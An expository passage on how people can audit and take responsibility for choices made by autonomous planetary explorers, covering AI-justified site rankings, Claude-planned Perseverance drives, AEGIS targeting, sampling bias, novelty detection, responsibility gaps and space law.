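The probe checks only part of each justification. One justification in the paper cites "possible hydrated minerals" and loose-looking material as reasons to give a site high priority. The probe can test whether the material is loose, but it cannot detect hydrated minerals. Touma and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o doesn't classify minerals by physical principles but infers likely scientific value from what it learned in training. The confidence score combines scientific value with how easy the material should be to scoop, so a successful scoop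 could make the model's scientific judgement look better than it was.

Touma and colleagues write that the justifications make the system's decisions fully traceable. The justifications record what GPT-4o wrote, but the experiments did not test whether the stated reasons had produced the ranking. The system can also ask GPT-4o for a justification after selecting a site, and that text cannot have caused the selection. The system chose similar targets in repeated trials, although the researchers judged this by eye and found it hard to measure. Such repeatability does not show that the stated reasons produced the choices, because a model that always favoured the first site on its list would be just as repeatable.

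Auditors could test whether a justification is faithful to how the machine made its choice by shuffling the site numbers and rerunning the choice, or by replacing the patch that supposedly showed hydrated minerals with plain sand. If the ranking stayed the same while the justification changed, the justification would not be faithful.

Operators can also steer the system in ordinary language, for instance by telling it to be more aggressive for the next 72 hours. Such an instruction contains no weights that a reviewer could use to recalculate the ranking. To replay the choice, a reviewer would need the exact instruction and the same version of GPT-4o, which the test system accessed through OpenAI's online service.

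### Checking a route instead of explaining it

Engineers had less need for a language model's reasons when they used Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. The rover drove 210 metres on December 8, 2025, and 246 metres on December 10, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and proposed waypoints, the points that mark out a route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

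Before sending the commands to the rover, the engineers ran them through its digital twin and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

The engineers could reject an unsafe route without knowing why Claude had proposed it. They knew what would make a route unsafe, and they could test it before the rover moved, using a simulator that did not depend on Claude's reasoning. On an explorer too far away for engineers to make such checks, a local supervisor program could run some of them. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes supervisors that can reject or interrupt a model's actions.

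The engineers' knowledge of the ground limited what the check could catch. Anthropic says the change at the corridor was based on pictures that Claude had not seen, but JPL writes that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. A reviewer would need the list of input files to resolve this difference, which matters because a route that looks careless to someone with the ground pictures might have been a sensible choice without them.

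Perseverance's own navigation software chose the detailed path between waypoints. Those choices are easier to explain because the software compares explicit alternatives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how a tool called Caspian displays the paths the rover considered on December 10, so planners can see why it took one over another. NASA also published a map of the planned and actual routes.

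### When the criterion is scientific interest

Scientists can check a machine's choice instead of relying on its explanation if they can state exactly what they want and an instrument can measure it. If they ask for rocks with more than a certain amount of chlorine, a laser measurement will show whether the chosen rock qualifies. An unfaithful explanation would do little harm to that measurement.

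Scientists often can't say in advance what would interest them, and the value of a rock may depend on what the rover finds a month later. No simulator can test whether a target is interesting the way the digital twin tested whether a route was safe. Checking the chosen rock also doesn't show whether the software rejected a better one.

A long run of good choices can hide a bad reason. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It performed very well at first, but its performance collapsed on X-rays from elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk, and made little use of the medical evidence in the images. Checking its answers at the original hospital would have found little wrong.

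The network that favoured the image centre could fail in the same way. While planners aimed the camera at good bedrock, the central rock would usually be a good target, and the network would pass every check. If the rover then photographed terrain nobody had seen, the central rock would be no better than any other. Robotic explorers are built to go to unfamiliar places, so the reason for a good choice matters more for them than for software that always works in the same setting.

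The network's reason for choosing rocks also affects how scientists can use the measurements, even though the measurements could be identical whatever the reason. If the network chose 50 pale rocks because they were pale, the data under-represent dark rocks. If it chose them because they were near the center of the image, the data reflect where people pointed the camera, and the share of pale rocks might be a fair estimate for that part of the landscape.

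Mission teams can get much of what they need by rerunning the network on altered pictures, without any written explanation. Before the network chooses targets in a new region, engineers could darken and move the rocks in the first pictures from there and see what changes its choice. They would have to repeat this as the terrain changed, and each test would cover only the factors they had thought to vary. The rover could also fire its laser at a few randomly chosen rocks that the network rejected, which might reveal a preference nobody had thought to test.

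## Judging whether the machine chose well

A machine's choice complies with its instructions if the target matches the profile, goals and limits that people supplied. It is scientifically valuable if measuring that target taught scientists more than measuring an alternative would have. An auditor can use the decision record to check whether a choice complied, but rarely to judge how valuable it was. The 93% success rate of AEGIS on Curiosity, for example, measures only compliance.

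A machine can follow its instructions correctly and still reach the wrong scientific conclusion. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes field tests in Arizona and Utah with Zoë, a rover that chose some of its own stops. Scientists gave Zoë a table that linked minerals to the ways the ground could have formed. In the first season, the table linked kaolinite, a clay mineral, to hot water but omitted its formation in soil. Zoë found kaolinite repeatedly and misjudged the origin of the ground each time. Because it had followed the table correctly, a compliance check would not have revealed the error.

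### Why worth is hard to measure

To judge how good a choice was, an auditor has to know what the rejected targets would have shown, and the rover usually drives away without measuring them. Suppose a rover chooses one of five rocks and its laser finds ordinary mudstone. If the other four were the same mudstone, no choice could have done better, but if one was a meteorite, the rover missed a better target. The auditor can't tell which happened from the laser data, because it is the same in both cases.

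Reviewers also know results that were unavailable when AEGIS chose its target. Its ranking includes no measure of chlorine, so the record chlorine reading on sol 1612, though valuable, is weak evidence that the software chose well. A dull result would likewise be weak evidence that it chose badly.

A mission could reduce hindsight bias by showing reviewers the original picture and the candidate targets, then asking which one they would measure, before showing them any results. It should also judge many choices together, because luck matters less over a hundred targets than over one.

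### Comparing the machine with scientists

Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must give people the same images and decision time that the machine had, rather than everything the rover sent back later. For AEGIS, a geologist would receive one greyscale navigation image, the scientists' aims for the campaign, and the four to eight minutes the software takes. The rover would then measure both chosen rocks, and other scientists would rate the results without knowing whether the geologist or the software had picked each rock.

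This comparison would show who chooses better under the same conditions, but not whether a mission should use the software. After a drive, the team's alternatives to AEGIS are to fire blindly or to wait for people on Earth to choose a target with more pictures and more time. Even if a geologist beat AEGIS in the eight-minute test, the mission could still gain from AEGIS because it saves a sol.

The tests with the rover Zoë come closest to a fair comparison. In October 2022, Zoë explored Yellow Cat Flat in Utah twice, first directed by five scientists working remotely and then autonomously. On the second run, it kept a map of the probability of each of six geological origins, updated the map after each measurement, and drove to the most uncertain place within 50 metres. Both runs began with the same map and had the same start and end points.

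The run directed by people, however, took 20.9 hours, while the rover's took 9.0. The design also called for equal numbers of stops, but the published hourly rates imply about 10 for the people and 41 for the rover. The same scientists took part in both runs, and they could revise Zoë's map between its command cycles using what they had learned when they were in charge.

| Yellow Cat Flat | Directed by people | Directed by the rover |
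|---|---:|---:|
| Duration | 20.9 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Distance per hour | 0.40 km | 0.59 km |
| Readings per hour from the spectrometer on the mast | 12.4 | 42.9 |
| Camera images per hour | 11.5 | 42.0 |

Noe Dobrea and colleagues report a higher "science yield" for the rover, but they define yield as the rate of data collection. The extra data did not change the final conclusions about how the ground formed, because the probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements. The test therefore shows that the rover worked faster, which is useful, but not that it chose better places.

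A geologist from outside the science team surveyed the site independently, which made it possible to check both interpretations. The survey found river and lake deposits, with signs of mild metamorphism and soil formation. Both interpretations were partly right. Zoë favoured deposits from rivers, lakes or the sea. The scientists described sediment that hot water and mild metamorphism had later altered, but did not specify how it was laid down.

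Other researchers have measured how often a machine agrees with experts. *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (2026) describes algorithms based on studies of how planetary scientists decide where to collect data. The algorithms predicted over 90% of the places that experts chose along a transect, a line across a site. This agreement is impressive if the aim is to relieve scientists of routine choices, but it does not show that the experts chose the best places.

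Experts can miss important things in a rover's pictures. Castaño, Anderson and colleagues (2003), in *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission*, describe an August 2002 field test near Flagstaff, Arizona, in which geologists working remotely failed to identify a piece of petrified wood. Scientists who had studied the pictures and also been at the site considered it one of the most important rocks there. A machine that always agreed with the remote geologists would have missed it too.

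Disagreements are more informative than agreements. In the LASSIE project, a robot suggests a location and gives a rationale, and the algorithms learn from cases where scientists decide differently. If the robot sometimes measured both locations, the team could also find out which was more useful.

### When the measured rocks misrepresent the rest

A rover can make a series of good choices and still give a false picture of the landscape. This is selection bias, which arises when the things measured differ systematically from the things left unmeasured. In the following invented example, a rover explores an area with 100 rocks. Twenty are veins that contain 30% of some mineral, and 80 are dull rocks that contain 5%. The true mean is 10%:

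(20 × 30 + 80 × 5) / 100 = 10

The scientists are interested in veins, so the software favours them. It measures 18 veins and 4 dull rocks, and the average of its measurements is about 25%:

(18 × 30 + 4 × 5) / 22 ≈ 25

Each measurement is accurate, and the software did what the scientists wanted. The average is wrong only as a description of the whole area.

If the software selected rocks by a random draw and recorded each rock's chance of selection, scientists can correct for selection bias by weighting each measurement by the inverse of that chance. This method is called inverse probability weighting.

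| | Rocks present | Rocks measured | Chance of selection | Rocks that each measurement represents | Estimated number of rocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Veins | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 20 |
| Dull rocks | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | 20 | 80 |

The weighted mean is (20 × 30 + 80 × 5) / 100, which is again 10%.

The correction works neatly here because the rover measured exactly the expected number of each kind. With two dull rocks, the same method would have given 13.3%, and with six, 8.6%. Each dull rock measured stands for 20, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably.

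The recorded chance must also account for everything that can prevent a measurement. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that whether data are missing can depend on how an experiment was carried out and on its outcome. Suppose half of the laser shots at dull rocks fail, leaving two good readings. If scientists use the original chance of 0.05, their estimate will be 13.3%. The true chance that a dull rock yields a reading is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which brings the estimate back to 10%.

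If the software always picks the top-ranked rock, and veins always rank above dull rocks, the rover measures only veins and reports a mean of 30%. The dull rocks had no chance of selection, so their weight would be one divided by zero. No further calculation could correct the mean, because the rover would send back the same data whatever the dull rocks contained. The true mean would be 6.8% if they contained 1% of the mineral and 22% if they contained 20%.

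AEGIS ranks rocks in this way, but only within one picture, so it will still measure a dull rock where no vein is in view. Using those rocks to represent all dull rocks would be risky, because the fluid that formed a vein may also have altered the rock beside it. Scientists also cannot use the AEGIS scores as weights, because a score is not a probability of selection.

People who use the data should know about the bias even when they cannot correct it. Wang and colleagues ask anyone evaluating a rover's route to report which places the rover could not reach, which observations it rejected, and whether its adaptive choices changed the mix of samples.

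### Leaving some choices to chance

A mission can avoid the worst of this problem by giving every candidate some chance of selection and recording that chance. For example, the software could follow the target profile 95% of the time and pick a candidate at random the other 5%. It would need to record the number of candidates and whether the choice was random.

AEGIS selected 596 targets for Curiosity in ten years of use. Choosing 5% of them at random would have meant about 30 random measurements. If the rocks were like those in the example, the average of those measurements would typically be within about 2 percentage points of the true mean. If random draws found the scientists' preferred material only 24% of the time, the rate expected of blind targeting, instead of 93%, the mission would have made about 21 fewer measurements of that material over the decade.

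That seems an acceptable loss, but 30 measurements spread over ten years are too few to describe any one type of terrain. In a campaign with only 20 targets, a 5% share is one target, which is almost useless for estimating the average. The team would need a larger share, perhaps a quarter, and the scientists would notice losing that many targets.

They could learn more from the same number of shots by limiting the random draws to rocks the rover rarely targets under the profile. In the example, the rover already measures nearly all the veins, so further random shots at veins would add little. The weighting still works when some rocks are more likely to be selected than others.

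Random draws often miss rare things. If one rock in 100 is of an unusual type, 30 draws have only about a 26% chance of including one. Castaño and colleagues similarly objected that choosing pictures for downlink by uniform sampling would favour the most common kind of rock and might omit the others. They proposed grouping rocks by appearance and sending examples from every group, which shows scientists the variety of rocks in an area. To estimate the average as well, scientists would need to know the size of each group and choose the examples within it at random.

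The case for random choices also depends on how scarce the observations are. A laser shot takes minutes, but a rover has a limited number of tubes for rock cores, and a flyby may offer one chance to photograph a plume. Random choices would be hard to justify for cores or plumes, especially if the scientists are looking for one extraordinary sample rather than an average. PIXL hardly needs random choices, because it takes a short reading at every point of its scan.

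A random draw from the list of candidates can't select a rock that the software failed to outline. Measuring a fixed spot avoids this problem. At each stop Zoë chose, its contact instruments measured the ground 20 cm in front of the rover, because the researchers wanted to keep human preferences out of the choice. Blind targeting on Curiosity worked similarly. A fixed spot isn't random, but it is chosen without regard to how the ground looks, so an occasional blind measurement could serve as a check on AEGIS.

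### Following chlorophyll underwater

The same bias affects robots that map the ocean. Underwater vehicles can measure chlorophyll, the green pigment in plankton, as they travel and use the readings to decide where to go next. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a system of two vehicles that sampled this way, but cautions that the work does not show that the resulting maps are unbiased.

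In an invented example, the water is 50 metres deep and contains a layer of plankton 5 metres thick. Chlorophyll is 4 micrograms per litre in the layer and 0.5 elsewhere, so the mean over the full depth is 0.85. A vehicle that takes 80% of its readings in the layer will get an average of 3.3, nearly four times the true mean. If it also collects water wherever chlorophyll peaks, its samples will represent the peaks rather than the whole area.

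Scientists could correct much of this error because the vehicle records its depth. They could average the readings inside and outside the layer separately, then weight each average by the share of the water it represents. But the data would not show a second, deeper layer if the vehicle never went there.

Letting the readings decide where to sample also introduces a subtler error. Suppose every patch of water contains 2 micrograms per litre, but the sensor is noisy and reads either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the first reading is 1, the vehicle leaves. If it is 3, the vehicle takes a second reading and records the average of the two. Patches with a first reading of 1 are mapped at 1, while those with a first reading of 3 are mapped at 2.5 on average. The whole map therefore averages 1.75, below the true value of 2.

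The vehicle could correct readings that were too high, but not those that were too low. Using only the first reading from each patch would remove this bias, but it would also waste the second readings. So an auditor of such a map needs the readings in the order they were taken and the rule that determined when the vehicle left a patch.

With two vehicles, scientists could let one follow the chlorophyll while the other travels along a path chosen at random beforehand. The second vehicle would spend much of its time in water with little plankton, but scientists could use its readings to check how far to trust the first vehicle's map. They would need to run both at the same time, because plankton drifts and grows. If the second vehicle came a day later, a difference between their readings might reflect a real change in the water.

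### Targets that no profile describes

Scientists cannot write a target profile for something they don't expect to find. A rover that picks targets at random might come across it, but a rover can search more efficiently with novelty detection, which ranks targets by how much they differ from those it has already seen.

*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) tested five methods of finding unusual rocks in pictures from Curiosity. The most successful, Isolation Forest, picks a property such as brightness at random, divides the rocks at a random value, and keeps dividing the groups. An unusual rock ends up alone after fewer divisions than a typical one. The method repeats this 100 times and ranks the rocks by the average number of divisions needed to isolate them.

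Raymond Francis, a member of the AEGIS team who co-wrote the paper, went through the pictures and marked targets that the science team might have found novel. The researchers then tested each method on 28 sols that had at least one such target, letting it choose two targets per sol. Each method could compare a sol's targets only with those from earlier sols, as it would have on Mars.

| Method | Novel targets found, out of a possible 54 |
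|---|---:|
| Isolation Forest, using brightness and shape | 34 |
| AEGIS | 23 |
| Random choice (average of ten runs) | 14.5 |

AEGIS was not selecting for novelty, so its lower score does not show that it chose badly. The result suggests that a mission relying only on target profiles would miss many unusual rocks. However, the score of 34 may be somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 12 combinations of method and image data, all tested on the same sols. One of the combinations found only 21 novel targets, fewer than AEGIS. The whole comparison also depends on one person's judgment of what was novel.

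Unusual targets are not always worth measuring. On sol 1400, several methods picked outlines that appeared to merge multiple rocks, which may have made their brightness statistics unusual. On sol 1685, some picked a layered rock that was partly under sand. The rock was novel enough to be a valid choice, but the laser would probably have hit the sand.

Novelty detection might have helped with the petrified wood near Flagstaff. When Castaño and colleagues ranked 25 of the rover's pictures by novelty, the one containing the wood came sixth. A rover using this ranking would have sent that picture if it could send six, but not if it could send only five. Six pictures chosen at random would have had a 24% chance of including it.

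People can also use novelty detection without giving it control of an instrument. *VAD4Space* (2026) aims to find unusual images for scientists to review. Its Mars test uses 477 pictures from Curiosity, 156 of which contain regions marked as novel. The methods learn only from pictures of typical geology, so nobody has to specify what a discovery would look like. But the test used only red, green and blue, although the camera had recorded more colour information, so the methods would have missed a rock that stood out only in the unused data.

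Zoë could contact the scientists if it found something that did not fit its hypotheses, such as a mineral missing from its table. This would not have caught the kaolinite error, because the table included kaolinite but listed only some of its origins. Noe Dobrea and colleagues concluded that another round of review by the scientists would have exposed the mistake.

For ordinary operations, Wagstaff and colleagues suggest choosing one target by profile and one by novelty after each drive. If the rover has time for only one, the novel target could take priority when its score passes a threshold the planners have set. An auditor would need that threshold and the collection of earlier targets as it stood on that sol, because a rock that was novel on one sol may no longer be novel a month later.

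## Who answers for a choice nobody reviewed

AEGIS can fire Perseverance's laser at a patch of soil that no person chose. Scientists set the target profile, engineers wrote the software and the mission team approved the plan, but none of them sees the picture before the laser fires. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for the result in cases like this, a problem they call a "responsibility gap".

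### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes this argument about machines that learn, and its first example is a vehicle on Mars. The vehicle photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and uses these records to judge new ground. It then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and the code correct, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained only after landing.

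The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody had control or foresight over the machine's choice.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the outcome.

Matthias applies this only to some machines. He normally holds the operator responsible if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. He also distinguishes software whose rules people can read and correct from neural networks, which people can check only by testing them. AEGIS is closer to software with readable rules, and its weights do not change by themselves on Mars. A rover that kept learning after landing would fit his argument better. A novelty detector would too, because the rocks it flags as unusual depend on what the rover has already seen.

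There can also be no moral problem when nobody is responsible for an outcome. Matthias describes a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole because a sandstorm and the radio delay kept the technician from preventing it. He says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap as a case where the leading theories assign less responsibility than we strongly intuit someone should bear.

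### Three failures

In the case of the unwanted soil, nobody could have foreseen that particular shot. But the team knew that AEGIS sometimes outlines soil where there is little bedrock, and the team controlled the profile, the direction of the camera and the decision to use AEGIS at all. It accepted a few bad shots in return for measurements it would otherwise have had to delay. If that was a reasonable trade, nobody did anything wrong and nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue more generally in *The risks of autonomous machines* that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, developers or regulators. An engineer who had known that the soil problem was getting much worse and had told nobody would be to blame for that silence.

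It is harder to say who answers for a spoiled sample. Suppose an earlier activity runs long, so the onboard planner starts drilling a core later in the day than usual. Because of an out-of-date table, the drill gets too little time to warm up and jams, and the rover loses a sample tube. One engineer supplied the table, another set the permitted start times, a third checked the simulation and a manager approved the plan. None of them could have foreseen the failure alone, but together they had the information needed to prevent it. The premise about control and foresight therefore holds for each person but not for the team.

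Sampling can also fail even when software has made no questionable choice. People chose the rock for Perseverance's first coring attempt, in August 2021, but it crumbled and left the tube empty.

The most serious case is contamination of a protected site. Microbes carried from Earth might multiply in a place on Mars that was warm and wet enough, and scientists might later mistake them for Martian life. Suppose a rover choosing its own path enters such a place. Its team would struggle to call this unforeseeable, because the danger was known long before launch and the team could have told the rover to keep out of any such areas already mapped. The team would have a better excuse if orbital pictures had shown no sign of damp ground. Even then, it would have chosen to let the rover drive without review across ground that nobody had seen up close.

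The premise that responsibility requires control and foresight is most convincing when responsibility means blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame from three other forms of responsibility: a person's duty to explain their reasons to others, a public body's duty to explain its actions to the public, and a duty to promote good outcomes. When a measurement is wasted, people usually want only an explanation. The scientist who wrote the profile can explain the profile without having controlled the shot, and NASA can explain to taxpayers why it lets software aim the laser.

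### Responsibility for delegating, and shared responsibility

One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for handing over a choice even if they could not control what followed. Gong (2025) would assign responsibility primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily took the step that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit personally.

The condition about giving up control correctly identifies the people who decided to use AEGIS. The condition about benefit works less well on a public mission. A scientist may expect data for a paper, but the engineer who supplied the out-of-date heating table gains nothing personally from that day's core. The rule could therefore draw attention away from the person who made the clearest mistake.

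Another reply is that responsibility is shared. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is really the problem of how groups act combined with the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can create responsibility gaps even without machines that learn.

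The idea of shared responsibility fits the case of the spoiled core well, but it does not settle who should have acted. If everyone is slightly responsible for checking the heating table, each person may assume that someone else has done it. A mission can avoid this by assigning the check to a named person before sending the plan to Mars.

However, a signature may not be enough. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act, such as declaring that they accept it. A manager who signs a plan can agree to answer questions about it. But signing does not teach the manager about the heating table, and an auditor should not treat the signature as evidence that the manager understood the risk.

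### Meaningful human control

A more demanding reply comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define two conditions for it:

- **Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about the world. If either changed, its behaviour would change to match.
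- **Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be present or to approve each action, so a rover on Mars can meet both.

AEGIS partly meets the tracking condition. In the earlier example of three rocks, its choice changed when the scientists changed the profile, so it responded to what they wanted. But a shadow on the slab also changed its choice, although neither the slab's geology nor the scientists' reasons had changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to decide how much reliability is enough. They describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A network that picked rocks because they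 were near the centre of the picture would fail the tracking condition in the same way, even if its choices looked good.

The tracing condition works like responsibility for drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Similarly, a person can be responsible for a machine's choice because of a decision they made earlier, but only if they understood the machine when they made that decision.

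Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a team can fail to meet this condition without anyone intending harm. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. A rover team could make the same mistake. Its engineers might know that AEGIS sometimes picks soil but consider targets the scientists' business, while the scientists accept responsibility for the targets without knowing about the problem.

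They also argue that operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. This gives designers of robotic explorers a moral reason to design the decision record together with the software. If AEGIS did not record candidates or scores, scientists could not learn its weaknesses and so could not responsibly decide when to use it.

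Meaningful human control does not guarantee a good result. AEGIS could perfectly follow a foolish profile written by a scientist who understood exactly what would happen. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, prefer to look for "control gaps", which arise when an agent's actual control differs from the control it morally ought to have. An auditor can look for these before anything goes wrong, for example by checking whether the rover's instructions specify which areas to avoid.

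### Who decides what on a mission

The scientists' target profile and the planners' camera direction go into a plan that the wider team checks and approves. Perseverance has about 800 flight rules, which limit what the team may command the rover to do. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that software checked only about 60 of them in the system prepared for landing, and that much of the remaining work was manual. The mission also has a formal process for requesting and reporting waivers.

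An auditor can use these checks and waivers to see who accepted a risk to the rover. They are less useful for finding out who accepted a scientific risk, because approval of the plan does not show that anyone reviewed the profile's scientific merit. A mission could fix this by recording the name of the scientist who chose the profile and a sentence on why it suits the terrain.

When the onboard planner (OBP) entered service, the team created a temporary role called the OBP Chair. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the Chair as the expert on the planner's behaviour, who took part in both uplink and downlink and produced the as-run copy of the plan. After about six months, the team divided these duties among other engineers. More than 150 staff had also taken part in a seven-session training course. Many people therefore learned how the planner worked, which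 helps with tracing, but the mission no longer had one person whose job was to explain it.

Castano and colleagues proposed a lasting version of this role for their imagined Neptune mission. The autonomy engineer would "own" the autonomous behaviour of the whole system and oversee how changes were merged into the main plan. Other engineers would own the performance of their subsystems, scientists would set and rank the goals, and a mission planner would oversee the combined plan. The proposed software would show who wrote each task.

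In the spoiled core example, an autonomy engineer would be a natural choice to compare the heating table with the latest permitted start time. But the engineer could also become a convenient scapegoat. If scientists ranked a dust-devil movie last and the planner dropped it, the engineer should have to explain why the planner did so, and the scientists should have to defend the ranking.

Castano and colleagues wrote in 2023 that onboard autonomy transfers "aspects of command authority" to the spacecraft. On Perseverance, people still choose which rocks to core and whether a sol is for driving or drilling. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team returns to the older system of timed commands when it updates the flight software or plans activities in safe mode, the protective state a spacecraft enters after a serious fault.

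### Reversibility as a test

A mission needs a rule for which choices software may make without review. One possible test is reversibility. Software may act alone if people could see the result afterwards and either undo it or try again without using too many resources. The table applies this test to Perseverance.

| Activity | What software may decide | What people decide | What a poor choice can cost |
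|---|---|---|---|
| Laser measurement | The target and the point on it | The profile and the camera's direction | A few minutes and a small pit in a rock |
| Longer X-ray reading | Which points get extra time | The rules and the limit on extra readings | Extra time that another point needed |
| Optional observation | When it runs, and whether it runs | Its priority and permitted times | A view of that day's weather |
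| Drive | The detailed path | The destination and safety limits | Time, or in the worst case the rover |
| Rock core | When the work starts | The rock | A sample tube and an altered rock |

Perseverance's operations are mostly consistent with the test. AEGIS may pick a laser target because the rover can usually fire again, but people choose which rocks to sample because sample tubes are scarce.

The rover took its first core under the planner's control only a week after the planner entered routine use, although some engineers had thought it should not be used for sampling at all. Hazelrig and colleagues recall hearing that this would be too complex and risky. The planner saves energy on drilling sols, so the team can try again sooner if an attempt fails.

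The team still restricts the planner during sampling. Waldram explains that switching the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts more mechanical load on the arm, which can make its force measurements less accurate, trigger a fault response or damage the hardware. The team therefore keeps the rover awake across several activities, although the planner could normally let it sleep between them.

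Reversibility is a better test of individual steps than of whole activities. After the empty tube in August 2021, at the next rock, the team had the rover stop and photograph the tube before sealing it. Drilling the rock was irreversible, but the team could delay sealing the tube until people had looked at the pictures.

Driving fits the test badly. A bad drive can be irreversible, as when the rover Spirit got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and never got free. Perseverance is still allowed to choose its own path because engineers can define hazards such as boulders in advance, and the rover can look for them as it moves. An irreversible action can therefore go unreviewed if people can define failure beforehand and the machine can detect it in time to stop. Choosing which rock to study doesn't meet these conditions when the rock's scientific value may become clear only months later.

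Missing one dust devil movie does little harm because the rover can film another on a different afternoon. But repeated omissions can bias the whole series of weather observations, so the team should apply the test to the pattern of choices as well as to each choice.

The test also assumes that waiting is safe. On a flyby of Triton, a spacecraft that waited for permission to photograph a plume would miss it, but turning the camera at once could leave part of the map unfinished. Neither loss is reversible, so people have to decide before the flyby which they would rather risk.

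### What the space treaties require

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The United States is therefore responsible for Perseverance, even though the California Institute of Technology, a private university, manages JPL under a NASA contract. This responsibility does not depend on finding a person who controlled the rover's choice.

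Article VI also requires states to authorise the activities of non-governmental bodies and keep them under "continuing supervision". It does not mention software or decision records. One could infer that a state cannot properly supervise a private explorer whose choices nobody can reconstruct. That is a sensible argument for keeping records, but it is an interpretation of the treaty. One could also argue that licensing the mission, setting limits and reviewing the explorer's reports is adequate supervision.

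Article XI comes closer to a duty to disclose evidence. States agree to inform the United Nations, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, as far as is feasible and practicable. A mission that published a rock's chemistry would be reporting a result, but the treaty does not explicitly require it to publish the candidate targets its software rejected.

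Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes on the Earth's surface, whether or not anyone was at fault. If the object damages another state's space object elsewhere, the launching state is liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. The convention defines damage as harm to people or property, so a wasted laser shot would not count.

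But if a rover choosing its own path crushed another country's instrument on Mars, the injured state would have to show human fault, perhaps in the testing of the software or in the decision to drive so close. The accused state would hold most of the evidence. The convention does not define fault, and no tribunal has applied this rule to a machine's choice. Commentators often interpret fault as a failure to take due care, but they have to infer what care a state owes when software chooses the path. Partners on the same mission may have even less reason to go to court, because NASA and foreign agencies commonly agree to waive claims for damage to each other's property.

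The rules on contamination relate more clearly to what a rover does. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore other worlds in a way that avoids harmful contamination, but it gives no detailed limits. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a policy that supplies many of them, including stricter requirements for "special regions" of Mars where organisms from Earth might reproduce. COSPAR's policy is not a treaty, but NASA makes planetary protection binding on its own missions through agency directives.

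COSPAR expects missions to Mars to document their plans for avoiding contamination and to report on how they carried out those plans. An auditor could use a rover's position records to check whether it entered a mapped special region. Deciding whether an unmapped damp patch qualified as a special region would be harder, because the auditor would need the pictures and measurements the rover had before it drove in. The contamination rules do not specifically require the driving software to save them.

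### What NASA and the European Union require

NASA's software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2, requires missions to control software versions, record changes and link requirements to tests. These records should help an auditor identify the software that ran on a particular sol, but the directive does not require AEGIS to keep every outline it rejected. For its largest projects, NASA also requires independent verification and validation, in which people outside the development team examine the software.

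NASA's mishap directive, NPR 8621.1, requires people to report and investigate events such as injuries, property damage and mission failures, and to preserve the evidence. A jammed drill might qualify, depending on the damage. The directive normally would not cover a poor choice of rock, so it would not require anyone to preserve evidence of that choice.

Federal AI policy adds another set of requirements through memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and to provide testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. The definition includes significant effects on safety and on high-value government property, so it arguably covers software that drives a rover. It would be much harder to argue that it covers the choice between two harmless rocks. NASA and the White House sometimes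 revise their rules, so an auditor should use the version that applied when the team approved the plan.

The European Union's AI Act has more explicit rules on logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies or public bodies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect, and they are unlikely to apply to AEGIS when they do. Choosing rocks is not among the uses the act classifies as high-risk, and the act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

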